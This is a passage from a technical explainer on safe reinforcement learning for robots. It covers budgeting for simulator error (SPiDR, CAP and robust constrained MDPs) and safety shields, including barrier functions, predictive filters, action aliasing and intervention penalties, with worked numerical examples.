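A designer can also test the numbers before training. Knox and colleagues recommend choosing two outcomes that people would rank the same way and checking that the reward function gives the same ranking. In the arm example, this would show that the collision scores higher than the slide. A second test finds the crash rate at which driving stops being worthwhile. Suppose a successful drive scores 10, a crash scores −90 and staying parked scores 0. Nine successes and one crash add up to zero, so driving scores better than parking as long as fewer than one trip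 in ten ends in a crash. Under all nine of the driving rewards, driving would still be worthwhile with more frequent crashes than the paper estimates for drunk drivers aged 16 and 17, although one of the nine was for a racing game.

These tests compare outcomes that the designer describes, so they don't check whether the simulator will predict those outcomes correctly. A finer penalty often relies on more of the simulator's predictions. A penalty for contact only requires it to predict whether the arm touches the fixture, while a penalty for damage also requires it to predict the contact force, which hand-built simulators often predict poorly. If the simulator predicts the slide correctly but understates the damage from the collision by more than a factor of ten, the 50 units appear as fewer than 5, and the collision again scores higher.

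## Can the simulator's own error be built into the constraint?

A designer who suspects that the simulator understates the cost can add a margin to it. A ledge trip has a simulated cost of 0.01 and a real cost of 0.10. Suppose the designer adds a margin m to the simulated cost of each ledge trip and keeps the budget at 0.005. The robot can then take the ledge with probability q as long as (0.01 + m)q ≤ 0.005, and its real fall rate is 0.10q.

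| Charge m per ledge trip | Chance of taking the ledge | Average return | Real fall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 8 | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 0.25 | 7 | 0.025 |
| 0.04 | 0.1 | 6.4 | 0.01 |
| 0.09 | 0.05 | 6.2 | 0.005 |
| 0.19 | 0.025 | 6.1 | 0.0025 |

The limit holds in reality only if m is at least 0.09, the gap between the real and simulated risk. A smaller m still reduces the number of falls, but not enough to meet the limit.

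The designer doesn't know the size of the simulator's error, so the margin has to be based on something else. One approach penalizes the policy for actions whose results the simulator can't predict confidently. Another requires the policy to satisfy the limit in every simulator in a chosen set.

### Why averaging over simulators is not enough

Robotics engineers usually deal with simulator error with domain randomisation. They train the policy in many simulators at once, each with different values for parameters such as mass, friction and motor strength. A constraint added to this setup normally limits the average cost over all the simulators.

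The average can be too low even when some of the simulators are right. Suppose half of the ledge robot's training simulators have a fall chance of 0.01 and half have the true chance of 0.10. The average is 0.055, so the robot takes the ledge about 9% of the time. Its real fall rate is then 0.009, nearly twice the limit.

*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which every simulator is close to reality and the policy still breaks its limit. An agent chooses once between a bold action and a cautious one. Either can lead to a state that brings a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 at every step from then on, or to a state that brings neither. With the error in the example set to 0.01, the chances of reaching the costly state are:

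| Action | Every simulator | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Cautious | 0.50 | 0.51 |

If the budget corresponds to a chance of 0.51, the trained policy takes the bold action, which exceeds the budget in reality. The excess is only about 2%, but averaging over more simulators of this kind can't remove it, because they all err in the same direction.

Training over a wider range of parameters may not be enough to keep a policy within its limit. When As and colleagues widened the range of a simulated race car's throttle parameter in steps from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, the policy broke its limit in the test simulator every time.

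### Charging for uncertainty

Two methods from 2020, MOPO and MOReL, use the reward to penalize policies for model uncertainty. Both were designed for offline learning, where the agent has a fixed set of recordings and can't collect more. MOPO fits several neural networks to the recordings and subtracts a penalty from the reward, which is larger when the networks are more uncertain. MOReL sends the agent to a final state with a low reward if it takes an action whose outcome the networks disagree on too much. As with any soft penalty, a large enough reward can outweigh these penalties.

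SPiDR instead adds the charge to the cost, where it uses up the budget. The method starts from a bound on the real cost:

C(π) ≤ Ĉ(π) + γL·E(π).

Ĉ(π) is the average cost over the randomised simulators. E(π) is the total discounted prediction error along the policy's simulated path, and L is the maximum rate at which the real future cost changes with the state. The bound measures errors using the Wasserstein distance, as Dann and colleagues did for the return.

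For example, suppose moving a robot by one metre changes its future cost by at most 20, and the simulator misplaces the robot by 1 mm at every step. At γ = 0.99, these errors add up to 0.1 m, so the real cost can exceed the simulated cost by at most 0.99 × 20 × 0.1, or about 2. A policy with a budget of 25 would have to keep its simulated cost below about 23.

The margin depends on the policy, because E(π) includes only the simulator errors that the policy encounters. Training can therefore reduce the margin by keeping the robot away from places where the simulator is inaccurate, which discourages policies that exploit those inaccuracies.

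To build the bound into training, As and colleagues replace the cost of each step with

c(s, a) + [γL/(1 − γ)]·D(s, a),

where D(s, a) is the error of the worst simulator in the range. They prove that a policy within budget under this new cost is also within budget in reality. The formula charges more than the bound requires. A charge of γL·D(s, a) per step would be enough, because adding it up over an episode already supplies the factor 1/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, the theoretical charge is 100 times too large, which makes the policy more cautious than necessary but doesn't affect the proof.

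Neither L nor D can be calculated without data from the real system. SPiDR therefore replaces the whole charge with an estimate based on how much the simulators disagree:

1. Run the policy in one of the randomised simulators.
2. At each step, give the same state and action to n other simulators and collect their predictions of the next state.
3. Calculate the variance of the predictions for each part of the state, such as a position or a speed, and add these variances to get v(s, a).
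4. Add λv(s, a) to the cost of the step, where λ is a weight that the designer chooses.
5. Train the policy on these costs with any method for constrained MDPs.

If four simulators place a car at 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 metres, the variance is 0.0125. At λ = 40, this adds a penalty of 0.5 to the step. If the positions were half as far apart, the penalty would be 0.125, because variance scales with the square of distance.

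As and colleagues varied the number of simulators, n, from 1 to 128 on three simulated walking and running tasks. The policies stayed within budget on all three when n was at least 8, and training took only slightly longer than with ordinary domain randomisation when n was at most 32.

### Tests on a race car and a walking robot

As and colleagues trained policies for two real machines entirely in simulation. The first was a small remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or leaving its area. Each collision incurred a cost equal to the car's kinetic energy, so harder impacts counted for more. The second was a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot that had to follow commands to walk and turn. It incurred a cost of 1 at any step when a joint moved beyond 75% of its limit in either direction. They tested each policy five times on the car and ten times on the Go1.

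Policies trained with ordinary domain randomisation met the limit in simulation on both machines but exceeded it by a wide margin in reality, while SPiDR's policies met it in both settings. On the Go1, the extra caution didn't noticeably reduce the reward. On the car, SPiDR's policies got a higher reward because the other policies drove faster and often overshot the goal. The pattern on the Go1 was the same with a different learning algorithm.

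The SPiDR paper also tests RAMU, an earlier method for safe learning under model error. RAMU's policies followed the commands in about 12% of trials on the Go1 and fell in the rest, while SPiDR's completed every trial. However, RAMU trained in a single simulator without randomisation, which the paper suggests is the main reason its policies fell.

A simpler approach is to leave the cost unchanged and train with a smaller budget. On the ledge this works just as well, since a simulated budget of 0.0005 also gives q = 0.05. On the real race car, budgets of 7.5 and even 0 reduced the cost but didn't bring it within the limit. The optimiser couldn't find a policy that met the zero budget even during training. A smaller budget also imposes the same caution everywhere, including in states that the simulator predicts well.

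Applying the limit to every episode doesn't solve the problem either. In a simulated pole-balancing task, Sauté RL broke the limit when the test dynamics differed from the training dynamics. It met the limit after As and colleagues added a large enough penalty for uncertainty.

The hardware results depend on λ, which the designers chose using the hardware. They first measured v in simulation and picked a range of λ values that made the charge about as large as the ordinary cost. They then tested the most cautious policy on the real robot and lowered λ until the real cost was close to the budget. The first real test is safe only if the starting λ is high enough, which in the paper designers must judge from what they know about the simulator's accuracy.

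### Adjusting the charge from real costs

Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a method called CAP that sets the weight automatically. It learns a simulator from the agent's experience, finds a policy that keeps the simulated cost plus a charge κu(s, a) within budget, and runs that policy for an episode in the real environment. Here u is a measure of the simulator's uncertainty. CAP then changes the weight to

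max(0, κ + α(C − d)),

where C is the cost of the episode and α sets how fast the weight moves.

This is the same kind of rule as a Lagrange multiplier update, except that κ changes only the weight on uncertainty, while a multiplier changes the weight on all costs. CAP also uses the real cost, so it can respond to errors that never appear in the simulated cost.

For a finite MDP, Ma and colleagues derive a cost penalty that keeps every policy during training within budget with high probability. The penalty shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has tried an action in a state, but it can remain very large. In an 8-by-8 grid with four actions, a 95% guarantee for a single policy sets u at about 8.9/√n. If each step costs at most 1 and γ = 0.99, the bound can multiply u by as much as 99. After 10,000 tries of every action in every state, the penalty could still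 be 8.8 per step, nearly nine times the largest possible cost. Ma and colleagues note that such penalties may leave no admissible policy, so they use the adjustable weight κ.

In tests on 100 random grids, CAP came close to the best possible return without breaking the limit during training. With κ fixed at zero, the agent reached the best return but broke the limit more often than any other version. Fixed weights of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 led to lower returns and still allowed some violations. Ma and colleagues suggest that any fixed value was too low for some grids and too high for others.

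The same problem appeared on two harder tasks. One was to keep the simulated runner HalfCheetah under a speed limit, and the other was to drive a car around a track without skidding, using only images as input. The policies often broke the limits when κ was 0 or 0.1, and hardly learned to earn any reward when κ was 10.

The adaptive version did much better on HalfCheetah. It reached a return of 1,456 after 100 episodes and broke the speed limit in fewer than two of them. A Lagrangian method needed 1,000 episodes to reach a similar return and broke the limit in 108. On the driving task, CAP's car skidded in 93 of 200 episodes. CAP's average cost was only 0.4 by the end of training, but the limit was zero.

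All of these "real" environments were simulations. On hardware, CAP's weight can rise only after the robot has broken the limit, whereas SPiDR's procedure starts with a high weight and lowers it.

### Requiring the limit in every simulator

Instead of estimating uncertainty, a designer can list the simulators that might be right and require the policy to meet the limit in all of them. This gives a robust constrained MDP:

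maximise the lowest R_p(π) subject to the highest C_p(π) ≤ d,

where R_p(π) and C_p(π) are the policy's return and cost in simulator p, and p ranges over the chosen set. If the real system is in the set, the limit holds in reality.

The simulator that gives the lowest return may not be the one that gives the highest cost. Consider a delivery robot whose motors may be up to 10% weaker or stronger than its specifications. Its return is lowest when the motors are weak, because it makes fewer deliveries, but its cost is highest when they are strong, because it breaks the speed limit more often. Training therefore has to estimate the two worst cases separately, although no single robot has motors that are both too weak and too strong.

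The worst simulator also depends on the policy. If a drone flies to the left of a tower, the most dangerous wind blows right, towards the tower, and if it flies to the right, the most dangerous wind blows left. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch*, Sun, He and colleagues (2024) identify this as a problem for earlier methods, which find the worst simulator for the current policy and then improve the policy as if that simulator would stay the worst. They also point out that the standard theory behind Lagrangian methods may not apply when the return and the cost come from different models.

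Most robust methods simplify the calculation by letting the worst-case model change at every step, a property known as rectangularity. The algorithm can then find the worst next step for each state and action separately. The simplification makes the policy more cautious, because it has to withstand combinations of models that may be impossible. For example, a drone would have to be safe in a wind that changes direction every fraction of a second, even if the real wind is steady and only its direction is unknown.

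Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues trained policies this way for simulated carts, walkers and four-legged robots in *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (2020). The agent acted in one standard simulator. At each step, three hand-picked variants of that simulator, for instance with poles of different lengths, also predicted the next state. The algorithm then updated its estimate of future return using the worst of the predictions, and separately did the same for future cost.

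They tested the policies in nine or ten further variants of each task. The table gives averages over six tasks for one of their two learning algorithms. The overshoot is how far a policy's average cost exceeded its limit, or zero if the policy met the limit.

| What training guarded against | Return | Overshoot |
|---|---|---|
| Neither worst case | 673 | 0.18 |
| Worst return only | 708 | 0.17 |
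| Worst cost only | 684 | 0.11 |
| Both | 734 | 0.10 |

Guarding against the worst return did little for safety, so the constraint needs its own worst case. Guarding against both the worst return and the worst constraint cost cut the overshoot almost in half and raised the return. But the remaining overshoot is large. In the four tasks for which the main text gives a limit, the limit is 0.1 or 0.115, so an overshoot of 0.10 means a cost about twice the limit. On one walking task, the robust policies stayed far below the limit, which Mankowitz and colleagues take as a sign of too much caution.

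Sun and colleagues adapt constrained policy optimisation, the trust-region method of Achiam and colleagues, to the robust problem. Each update first searches for a nearby policy with a better worst-case return, then moves to the closest policy that meets the limit in the worst case. They use gradient descent over the set of models to find the worst model for the return and the worst for the limit.

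The paper also bounds how far past the limit an update can take the policy, but this bound is even looser than the original one. With two actions, γ = 0.99 and a trust region of 0.01, it allows a violation of at least 300,000. The limit is a minimum for a total that can't exceed 100, so the bound rules nothing out at these settings. In tests, the method met the worst-case limit on all three small problems, while an ordinary constrained method failed on two.

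A robust method can also miss a danger that its set includes. *Policy Learning for Robust Markov Decision Process with a Mismatched Generative Model* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2022) gives an example, without constraints, in which one state is unreachable in the simulator but may be reachable in reality. Robust versions of two standard learning algorithms never visited that state in 20,000 interactions, so they could not learn its value, and both chose poor policies when the possible mismatch was large. The paper's own method succeeded because it can start the simulator in any state and try every action there.

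Mankowitz and colleagues' agents may have a similar weakness. They see single steps from the variants but act only in the standard simulator, so they may never practise in states that arise only in the variants.

The set still has to include the real environment, or one at least as dangerous. If the designer considers fall chances on the ledge between 0.005 and 0.05, the robust policy takes the ledge 10% of the time and falls in 1% of real episodes, twice the limit. The set has to extend to the real fall chance of 0.10, which is the same requirement as a charge of 0.09.

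### Errors that all the simulators share

Disagreement between simulators reveals only the errors they don't share. Suppose the ledge robot trains in eight simulators that have different masses and motor strengths but share the same overestimate of grip. Their predicted fall chances might range from 0.008 to 0.012, which is close agreement, even though all eight are wrong by a factor of about ten.

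If the charge is the weight times the width of this range, the weight has to be 22.5 to produce the 0.09 needed. Nothing in the simulators indicates that it should be so high. CAP could reach this value by counting real falls, but the same weight would then apply everywhere else. If the simulators' predictions for a harmless gravel path differed by 0.04, the path would carry a charge of 0.9 and the robot would almost never use it. If the simulators agreed exactly about the ledge, the charge there would be zero at any weight.

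The example with the bold and cautious actions has the same flaw. The paper numbers the costly state 1 and the harmless state 2, so the variance of the predicted state is 0.2499 after the bold action and 0.25 after the cautious one. The penalty for the riskier action is therefore very slightly smaller.

SPiDR's main safety theorem isn't affected, because it assumes a charge based on the true error. The problem arises when the variance takes the place of that error. A second theorem justifies this step by showing that, with high probability,

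D(s, a) ≤ C₁v(s, a) + C₂ε + terms that shrink as n grows.

The theorem makes two assumptions that exclude the most dangerous shared errors. The first is that, at every state and action, the simulators' predictions lie at an average distance of at least c₃ from their mean, which rules out simulators that agree exactly. The second is that reality is close to the mixture of all the simulators, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of at most ε. If something can happen in reality but has zero probability in every simulator, the divergence is infinite and the theorem doesn't apply.

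Smaller shared errors fall under the term C₂ε, which the variance doesn't measure. On the ledge, the divergence between the real and simulated chances of a fall is about 0.14. A large enough λ can cover this term, because the minimum spread keeps the variance at or above c₃². But the designer has to know ε to choose λ, and ε depends on the real system.

Experiments can partly show how well disagreement tracks real error. On six simulated tasks, As and colleagues compared the total charge with the actual difference between training and test costs. The charge was at least as large as the difference on all six, though only barely on a task with a walking humanoid. They compared only totals and used a weight they had chosen to work well, so the result doesn't establish that the charge was highest where the simulator was most wrong.

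Some of these tasks did include shared errors. In one navigation task, the training simulators differed only in motor strength, while the test also changed the robot's mass by up to 5% and its damping by up to 40%. In the race car task, all the training simulators left out the forces between the tyres and the ground, which the test simulator included. SPiDR met the limit in both tasks and was the only method to do so in the race car task.

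A likely reason is that different errors often matter in the same situations. When As and colleagues mapped the disagreement for a pole hinged to a cart, it generally grew with the size of the action. Whenever the motor was pushing, the disagreement peaked when the pole was nearly upright. Small errors of any kind have large effects there, so disagreement about the motor can serve as a proxy for the effect of an error in the pole's length. Disagreement about the motors would be less useful on the ledge if the robot's grip mattered much more than its motors.

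In Bhamidipaty and colleagues' maze experiment, choosing questions by disagreement worked better than spreading them evenly, which is some indirect evidence that disagreement can locate errors.

Copies of a learned simulator have an additional source of shared error because they usually train on the same recordings. If those recordings, like Singh's, contain no falls, all the networks in an ensemble could wrongly predict that the robot will stay upright. Adding networks or varying their starting weights doesn't supply the missing examples.

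## How does a shield work, and how does it change learning?

A shield can enforce a limit even on a policy that has learned nothing yet, whereas budgets and penalties, including those for uncertainty, work by changing what the policy learns. The shield needs a model of what each action could lead to and a way to tell which states are safe.

### Building a shield for a small problem

In this example, a drone flies straight towards a wall. Its state consists of its speed, from 0 to 3 cells per step, and the number of free cells between it and the wall. At each step it can slow down by 1, hold its speed or speed up by 1, and it then flies the number of cells given by its new speed. If it is moving, a gust may carry it one cell further.

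The designer first writes the safety rule, which here is that the drone must never hit the wall. As *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* explains, this rule is independent of the agent's learning objective, so the same shield works whether the drone delivers parcels or takes photographs.

The designer then models only the parts of the dynamics that are relevant to the rule. The parcel's destination doesn't affect whether the drone hits the wall, so the designer leaves it out. This saves a lot of computation, because on a grid of 100 by 100 cells, tracking the destination as well as the drone's position would raise the number of states from 10,000 to 100 million. The designer also leaves out how likely gusts are and treats the wind as an opponent that can produce a gust at any step. The shield therefore works however often gusts come, as long as none pushes the drone more than one cell.

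An algorithm works backwards from the collision to find the states from which the drone can always keep the rule. At speed 2, the drone can slow only to 1, and a gust can then carry it 2 cells, so it may hit the wall if it has fewer than 2 free cells. At speed 3, it can slow only to 2 and may cover 3 cells, so it needs at least 3 free cells. The algorithm marks states with too few free cells as dangerous.

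On its second pass, the algorithm looks for states where every action could lead to a dangerous state. At speed 3 with 3 or 4 free cells, the drone can slow to speed 2 without hitting the wall, but a gust would leave it with fewer than 2 free cells, so these states are dangerous too. A third pass finds no more, so the algorithm stops. The drone is safe anywhere at speeds of 0 and 1, at speed 2 with at least 2 free cells, and at speed 3 with at least 5.

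Game theorists call these safe states the winning region, which is the viability kernel for the worst possible wind. Finding this region takes time proportional to the size of the model. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, current methods can handle billions of states, although real applications may need far more.

The finished shield allows an action only if every possible result lies in the winning region. At speed 2, it works as follows:

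| Free cells | Slow to 1 | Hold at 2 | Speed up to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |
| 5 to 8 | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |
| 9 or more | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

With 8 free cells, the shield blocks speeding up even though the collision would come three steps later. Every safe state has at least one allowed action, so a drone that starts in a safe state always has a move available. The shield blocks an action only if the wind could force a collision afterward.

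### Offering a list or correcting the choice

In pre-shielding, the policy chooses from a list of allowed actions, while in post-shielding the shield corrects the policy's choice afterwards. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) surveys 47 papers on shields with hard guarantees and sorts them into three groups. Masking removes unsafe actions from the policy's options. Replacement swaps an unsafe action for a safe one, which may be a random choice or a fixed fallback such as braking. Projection swaps an unsafe action for the closest safe one.

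These methods are equally safe but produce different behaviour. Suppose the drone is at speed 2 with 6 free cells, and its policy assigns probability 0.5 to slowing down, 0.3 to holding its speed and 0.2 to speeding up. The shield blocks speeding up.

| Method | Slows down | Holds speed |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| Replacement with a random safe action | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Replacement with braking | 0.7 | 0.3 |
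| Projection | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Masking keeps the policy's relative preferences among the safe actions, here 5 to 3. Several common learning algorithms have versions that accept a list of forbidden actions. But masking requires the shield to check every action in advance, while replacing unsafe actions with braking requires only one action known to be safe. Krasowski and colleagues note that such a fallback is the only feasible option when computing the full set of safe actions would take too long.

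Post-shielding is easier to add to an existing algorithm because it just overwrites the action. It can slow exploration, and it can also disrupt learning because the reward comes from an action the policy didn't choose.

### Shields that allow some risk

If gusts could have any strength, the drone would never be completely safe while moving, and the shield would have to keep it hovering. A designer may prefer to accept a small probability of failure, ε. Designers usually set a horizon of h steps, such as the length of a mission, because even a tiny risk per step makes failure nearly certain over unlimited time. A probabilistic shield then allows an action if the best possible choices afterwards would keep the probability of failure within h steps at or below ε.

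Because the shield judges each action by the lowest achievable risk, it can allow a series of actions that together exceed the limit. Suppose a robot passes a slippery ramp ten times a day, has a 5% chance of falling each time it uses the ramp, and may fall on at most 10% of days. The shield calculates a risk of only 5% for each crossing, since the robot could avoid the ramp for the rest of the day, and so allows every one. A robot that uses the ramp all ten times will fall on about 40% of days. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges that a policy behind such a shield can break the limit.

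A shield that keeps a record of past risks can prevent this. It would allow two crossings, with a total risk of 9.75%, and block the third. But it restricts the robot because of past risks that caused no harm, and such shields are hard to compute.

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) examines the general problem of using a shield to limit overall risk. A common design, the δ-shield, blocks an action if its risk is too many times higher than that of the safest action in the same state. It keeps no record of earlier risks, so it can't guarantee any limit on overall risk.

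They also prove that no shield can both guarantee a limit on the probability of failure and never interfere with a safe policy. Their counterexample amounts to a coin toss that sends an agent to room 1 or room 2. Each room has one fatal action and one harmless one, and the limit is 0.5. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one room meets the limit, but a policy that takes it in both always fails. When the agent is in room 1, the shield cannot determine what the policy would have done in room 2. If it allows the fatal action in both rooms, it is unsafe, and if it blocks the action in either room, it interferes with a safe policy. A record of past risks doesn't help, because it covers only the room the agent entered.

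The shield must therefore assume how risky the agent would be in the other room. An optimistic shield assumes the best case, in which the agent would be harmless there. A fatal action in this room then brings the total risk to exactly 0.5, so the shield allows it. By the same reasoning, it also allows the fatal action in the other room. A pessimistic shield assumes the worst case and blocks the fatal action in both rooms. In experiments by Heck and colleagues, pessimistic shields allowed the same actions as shields with no tolerance for avoidable risk, while optimistic shields blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions.

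A compromise is to allow the fatal action in room 1 and block it in room 2, or the reverse. Heck and colleagues call such a shield saturated: it stays within the risk limit, but allowing any further policy would exceed that limit. They have no direct way to compute one for a larger problem, so their method starts with a cautious shield and goes through a log of situations and the actions the agent tried to take, adding permissions that keep the total risk within the limit. The method can also run while the agent is acting. In their tests, shields built this way kept their guarantee and were significantly more permissive than the other safe shields. The main weakness is that building a permissive shield may require a very large log.

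### Barrier functions and predictive filters

A real drone's position and speed vary continuously, so a designer can't list its states and actions one by one. Shields for such systems usually look for the smallest correction that makes the proposed action safe. If the policy proposes a, the shield carries out

ã = the action â that minimises ‖â − a‖², subject to φ(s, â) = 1,

where φ(s, â) is 1 if the safety check can confirm that â is safe in state s, and 0 otherwise. A safe proposal needs no correction and passes through unchanged.

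One way to write the check uses a control barrier function, h(s), which is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The action must satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −kh,

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and k is a positive constant. Far from the edge, h may fall quickly. Near the edge it may fall only slowly, and at the edge it may not fall at all.

Suppose a robot is x metres from a wall and its action sets two speeds, u towards the wall and w along it. Let h = x. Since h falls at rate u, the condition becomes u ≤ kx. If k is 1 per second and the robot is 1 metre away, it may approach at up to 1 m/s. If the policy proposes u = 3 m/s and w = 1 m/s, the smallest correction reduces u to 1 m/s and leaves w unchanged. If wind might push the robot towards the wall at up to 0.2 m/s, the limit on u drops to 0.8 m/s.

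For a vehicle that can't change speed instantly, the barrier function must account for speed as well as distance. If a car can brake at 5 m/s², it needs v²/10 metres to stop from a speed of v, so a suitable barrier function is h = x − v²/10, where x is the distance to the wall. At 20 m/s, h reaches zero 40 metres from the wall. Krasowski and colleagues point out that barrier functions are generally not easy to find, especially when obstacles move. Once the designer has one, the correction is quick to compute if the action enters the equations of motion linearly.

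A predictive filter doesn't need a barrier function. At every step, it searches for a plan of L actions whose first action is as close as possible to the proposal:

minimise ‖a₀ − a‖² over a₀, a₁, …, a_{L−1},

subject to the model's predictions, with every predicted state within the limits and the last one in a terminal set M. The terminal set contains states where a known backup controller can keep the robot safe for ever. For a drone, it could be all the states in which it hovers away from obstacles. The filter carries out only a₀ and then plans again. If it finds no valid plan at the next step, the robot continues with the previous one, which ends in the terminal set.

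The plan has to be long enough to reach the terminal set. In the wall example, a drone that speeds up from 2 to 3 needs three more steps to come to a hover, which makes four steps in total. A filter that plans only three steps ahead would block this speed-up even if the wall were a kilometre away.

Longer plans take more computation, and the filter has to solve the problem while the robot is moving. An alternative is to compute the whole continuous winning region in advance. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a standard method for this, also handles bounded disturbances, but it becomes infeasible for systems with more than about four state variables.

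### When several proposals lead to one action

A shield's corrections can hide differences between actions that the agent needs in order to learn. At 1 metre from the wall, the shield reduces approach speeds of 1.5, 3 and 5 m/s to 1 m/s, so the robot moves the same way and receives the same reward in all three cases. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*.

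Suppose the best approach speed is 0.5 m/s and the policy proposes 3 m/s. Training normally tries small changes and keeps those that raise the return. Changing 3 to 2.9 doesn't affect the return, because the shield corrects both to the same speed, so the policy doesn't learn to slow down. It can still improve its sideways speed, which the shield doesn't correct. In general, projection removes information about how far an unsafe proposal lies outside the safe set, but keeps information about movement along the set's edge.

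How much this harms learning depends on where the algorithm places the shield. It can treat the shield as part of the environment, in which case it records that the policy's proposed action, 3 m/s, led to whatever the robot did. This leaves the learning algorithm unchanged, so it keeps any theoretical guarantees it has. Alternatively, the shield can be the last layer of the policy. The policy's action is then the corrected 1 m/s, and training calculates how each change in the proposal would change the corrected action.

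Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is the same under both options. Every update is also the same for algorithms that use random policies and predict the return from the state alone. The two options differ for algorithms with deterministic policies. These algorithms learn from a critic, a neural network that predicts the return of each action.

With the shield in the environment, a perfect critic would give the same value to every approach speed above 1 m/s. Its slope there would be zero, so the policy would get stuck. A real critic is approximate, so its predictions may still slope in a useful direction. With the shield in the policy, the gradient passes through the correction. If the proposal changes by (Δu, Δw), the corrected action changes by (0, Δw), so the first component of the gradient is zero however good the critic is. In a corner between two walls, both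 components can be zero.

Experiments by Markgraf and colleagues support this analysis. They trained TD3, a deterministic-policy algorithm, on four simulated tasks. Average returns were higher with the shield in the environment than in the policy for balancing a quadrotor (−49 versus −66), steering around obstacles (−34 versus −51) and managing a building's heating and battery (−16 versus −26). Some training runs on these tasks never converged with the shield in the policy. On the fourth task, balancing a pendulum, the policy version did slightly better (−10.5 versus −11.5).

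### Replacing, projecting and masking compared

Krasowski and colleagues compared the three types of correction on a pendulum and on a simulated quadrotor that moved in a vertical plane and had to hover at a set point. They used five learning algorithms and ran each combination ten times. All the shields used the same precomputed set of safe states, which allowed for bounded disturbances.

The shielded agents never broke the limits, but agents without a shield still broke them after their learning had levelled off. Shielded agents also earned more reward at the start of training and converged about as fast as the others or faster. One likely reason is that they had fewer actions to explore.

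Replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones earned the highest average reward on the quadrotor, and this shield intervened much less often than the projection shield. Random replacement tries actions from all over the safe set, while projection always moves an unsafe proposal to the edge of the set. Krasowski and colleagues found that moving to the edge often left few safe actions at the next step. After several unsafe proposals in a row, there could be hardly any left. Small numerical errors also sometimes left the projection optimisation without a solution, so projection needed a fallback as well.

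Masking worked well when the actions were discrete but had mixed results on the quadrotor, which has continuous actions. For continuous actions, the study's method shrinks the policy's whole action range around its centre until it fits inside the safe range. If actions run from −1 to 1 and those from −1 to 0.2 are safe, the policy can use only −0.2 to 0.2, a third of the safe range. A proposed action of 0.5 becomes 0.1.

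Krasowski and colleagues also tested which action the agent should learn from after a correction. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends linking the reward to the action that the shield chose. In these tests, doing so helped with projection but made replacement worse, particularly for PPO. PPO assumes that its data come from its current policy, but a corrected action may be one that this policy would almost never choose.

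For both replacement and projection, keeping the agent's original proposal and subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the shield intervened gave the highest return and the fewest interventions. It also gave a higher return than the unshielded agents' average. The comparison covers two simple balancing tasks in which the safest place is also the goal, so a penalty for approaching the edge of the safe set pushes the agent towards higher rewards.

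### Charging for interventions

A penalty can restore the information that aliasing removes. If the penalty is proportional to the square of the correction, then at 1 metre from the wall a proposal of 3 m/s receives four times the penalty of a proposal of 2 m/s, because the shield reduces them by 2 m/s and 1 m/s respectively. This gives the agent a reason to propose lower speeds, even though the robot moves the same way in both cases.

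In theory, such a penalty doesn't have to reduce the return, because for any policy that relies on corrections, another policy could propose the corrected actions directly. The robot would behave identically and incur no penalty. In practice, the agent has to find that policy, and the penalty can make that harder. Markgraf and colleagues tested several penalty weights with TD3 and the shield in the environment. The table gives the average return, with the number of interventions per episode in brackets.

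| Task | No penalty | Weight 0.5 | Weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor | −49.4 (194) | −43.8 (64) | −42.8 (46) |
| Obstacles | −34.2 (84) | −32.7 (80) | −48.1 (97) |
| Building energy | −16.1 (17) | −20.0 (0.4) | −20.9 (0) |
| Pendulum | −11.5 (0.01) | −29.3 (0) | −45.5 (0) |

The penalty helped on the quadrotor, although returns varied widely between runs. On the pendulum, the policy already needed little correction, and the penalty made it worse. On the obstacle task, the heavier penalty lowered the return and increased the number of interventions. An obstacle always lies between the robot and its goal in this task, so the best safe route runs close to the edge of the safe set, where a slightly wrong proposed action triggers a correction.

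The result can also depend on the learning algorithm. With A2C, which uses a stochastic policy, the agent trained without a penalty did badly on the pendulum, with a return of −177 and 170 interventions per episode. A penalty weight of 0.5 improved the return to −25 and reduced interventions to 0.5 per episode, but a weight of 2 gave a return of −156. The better results in the Krasowski benchmark are a good reason to try an intervention penalty, but its weight needs as much tuning as any other penalty weight.

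If the shield is part of the policy, a penalty in the reward can't restore the missing part of the gradient, because the gradient is still calculated through the correction. One remedy adds the squared size of the correction directly to the training loss, which pulls an unsafe proposal only as far as the edge of the safe set. Markgraf and colleagues propose a second critic that predicts the total of future corrections, so the policy can also learn to avoid states where it would need them. On each of the four tasks, at least one of these remedies matched or beat the penalised version with the shield in the environment. However, building the shield into the policy made training about 4 to 12 times slower.

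### Taking the shield away

Removing a shield after training, for instance because the robot's computer is too slow to run it, is risky, as the ledge example shows. Suppose a shield blocks the step onto the ledge and sends the robot along the long route instead. The robot now earns 6 whatever it proposes, so its return no longer depends on q, the probability that it chooses the ledge, and provides no signal for changing q. If q starts at 0.5, it can still be 0.5 at the end of training. Without the shield, the robot would then take the ledge half the time and fall in 5% of real episodes.

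Adding a penalty of p for each intervention fixes this. The score becomes 6 − pq, and the best policy never proposes the ledge. Any intervention penalty above zero is enough, because a blocked step onto the ledge brings no extra reward for the penalty to outweigh. A penalty for falls, by contrast, had to exceed 400 in the simulator.

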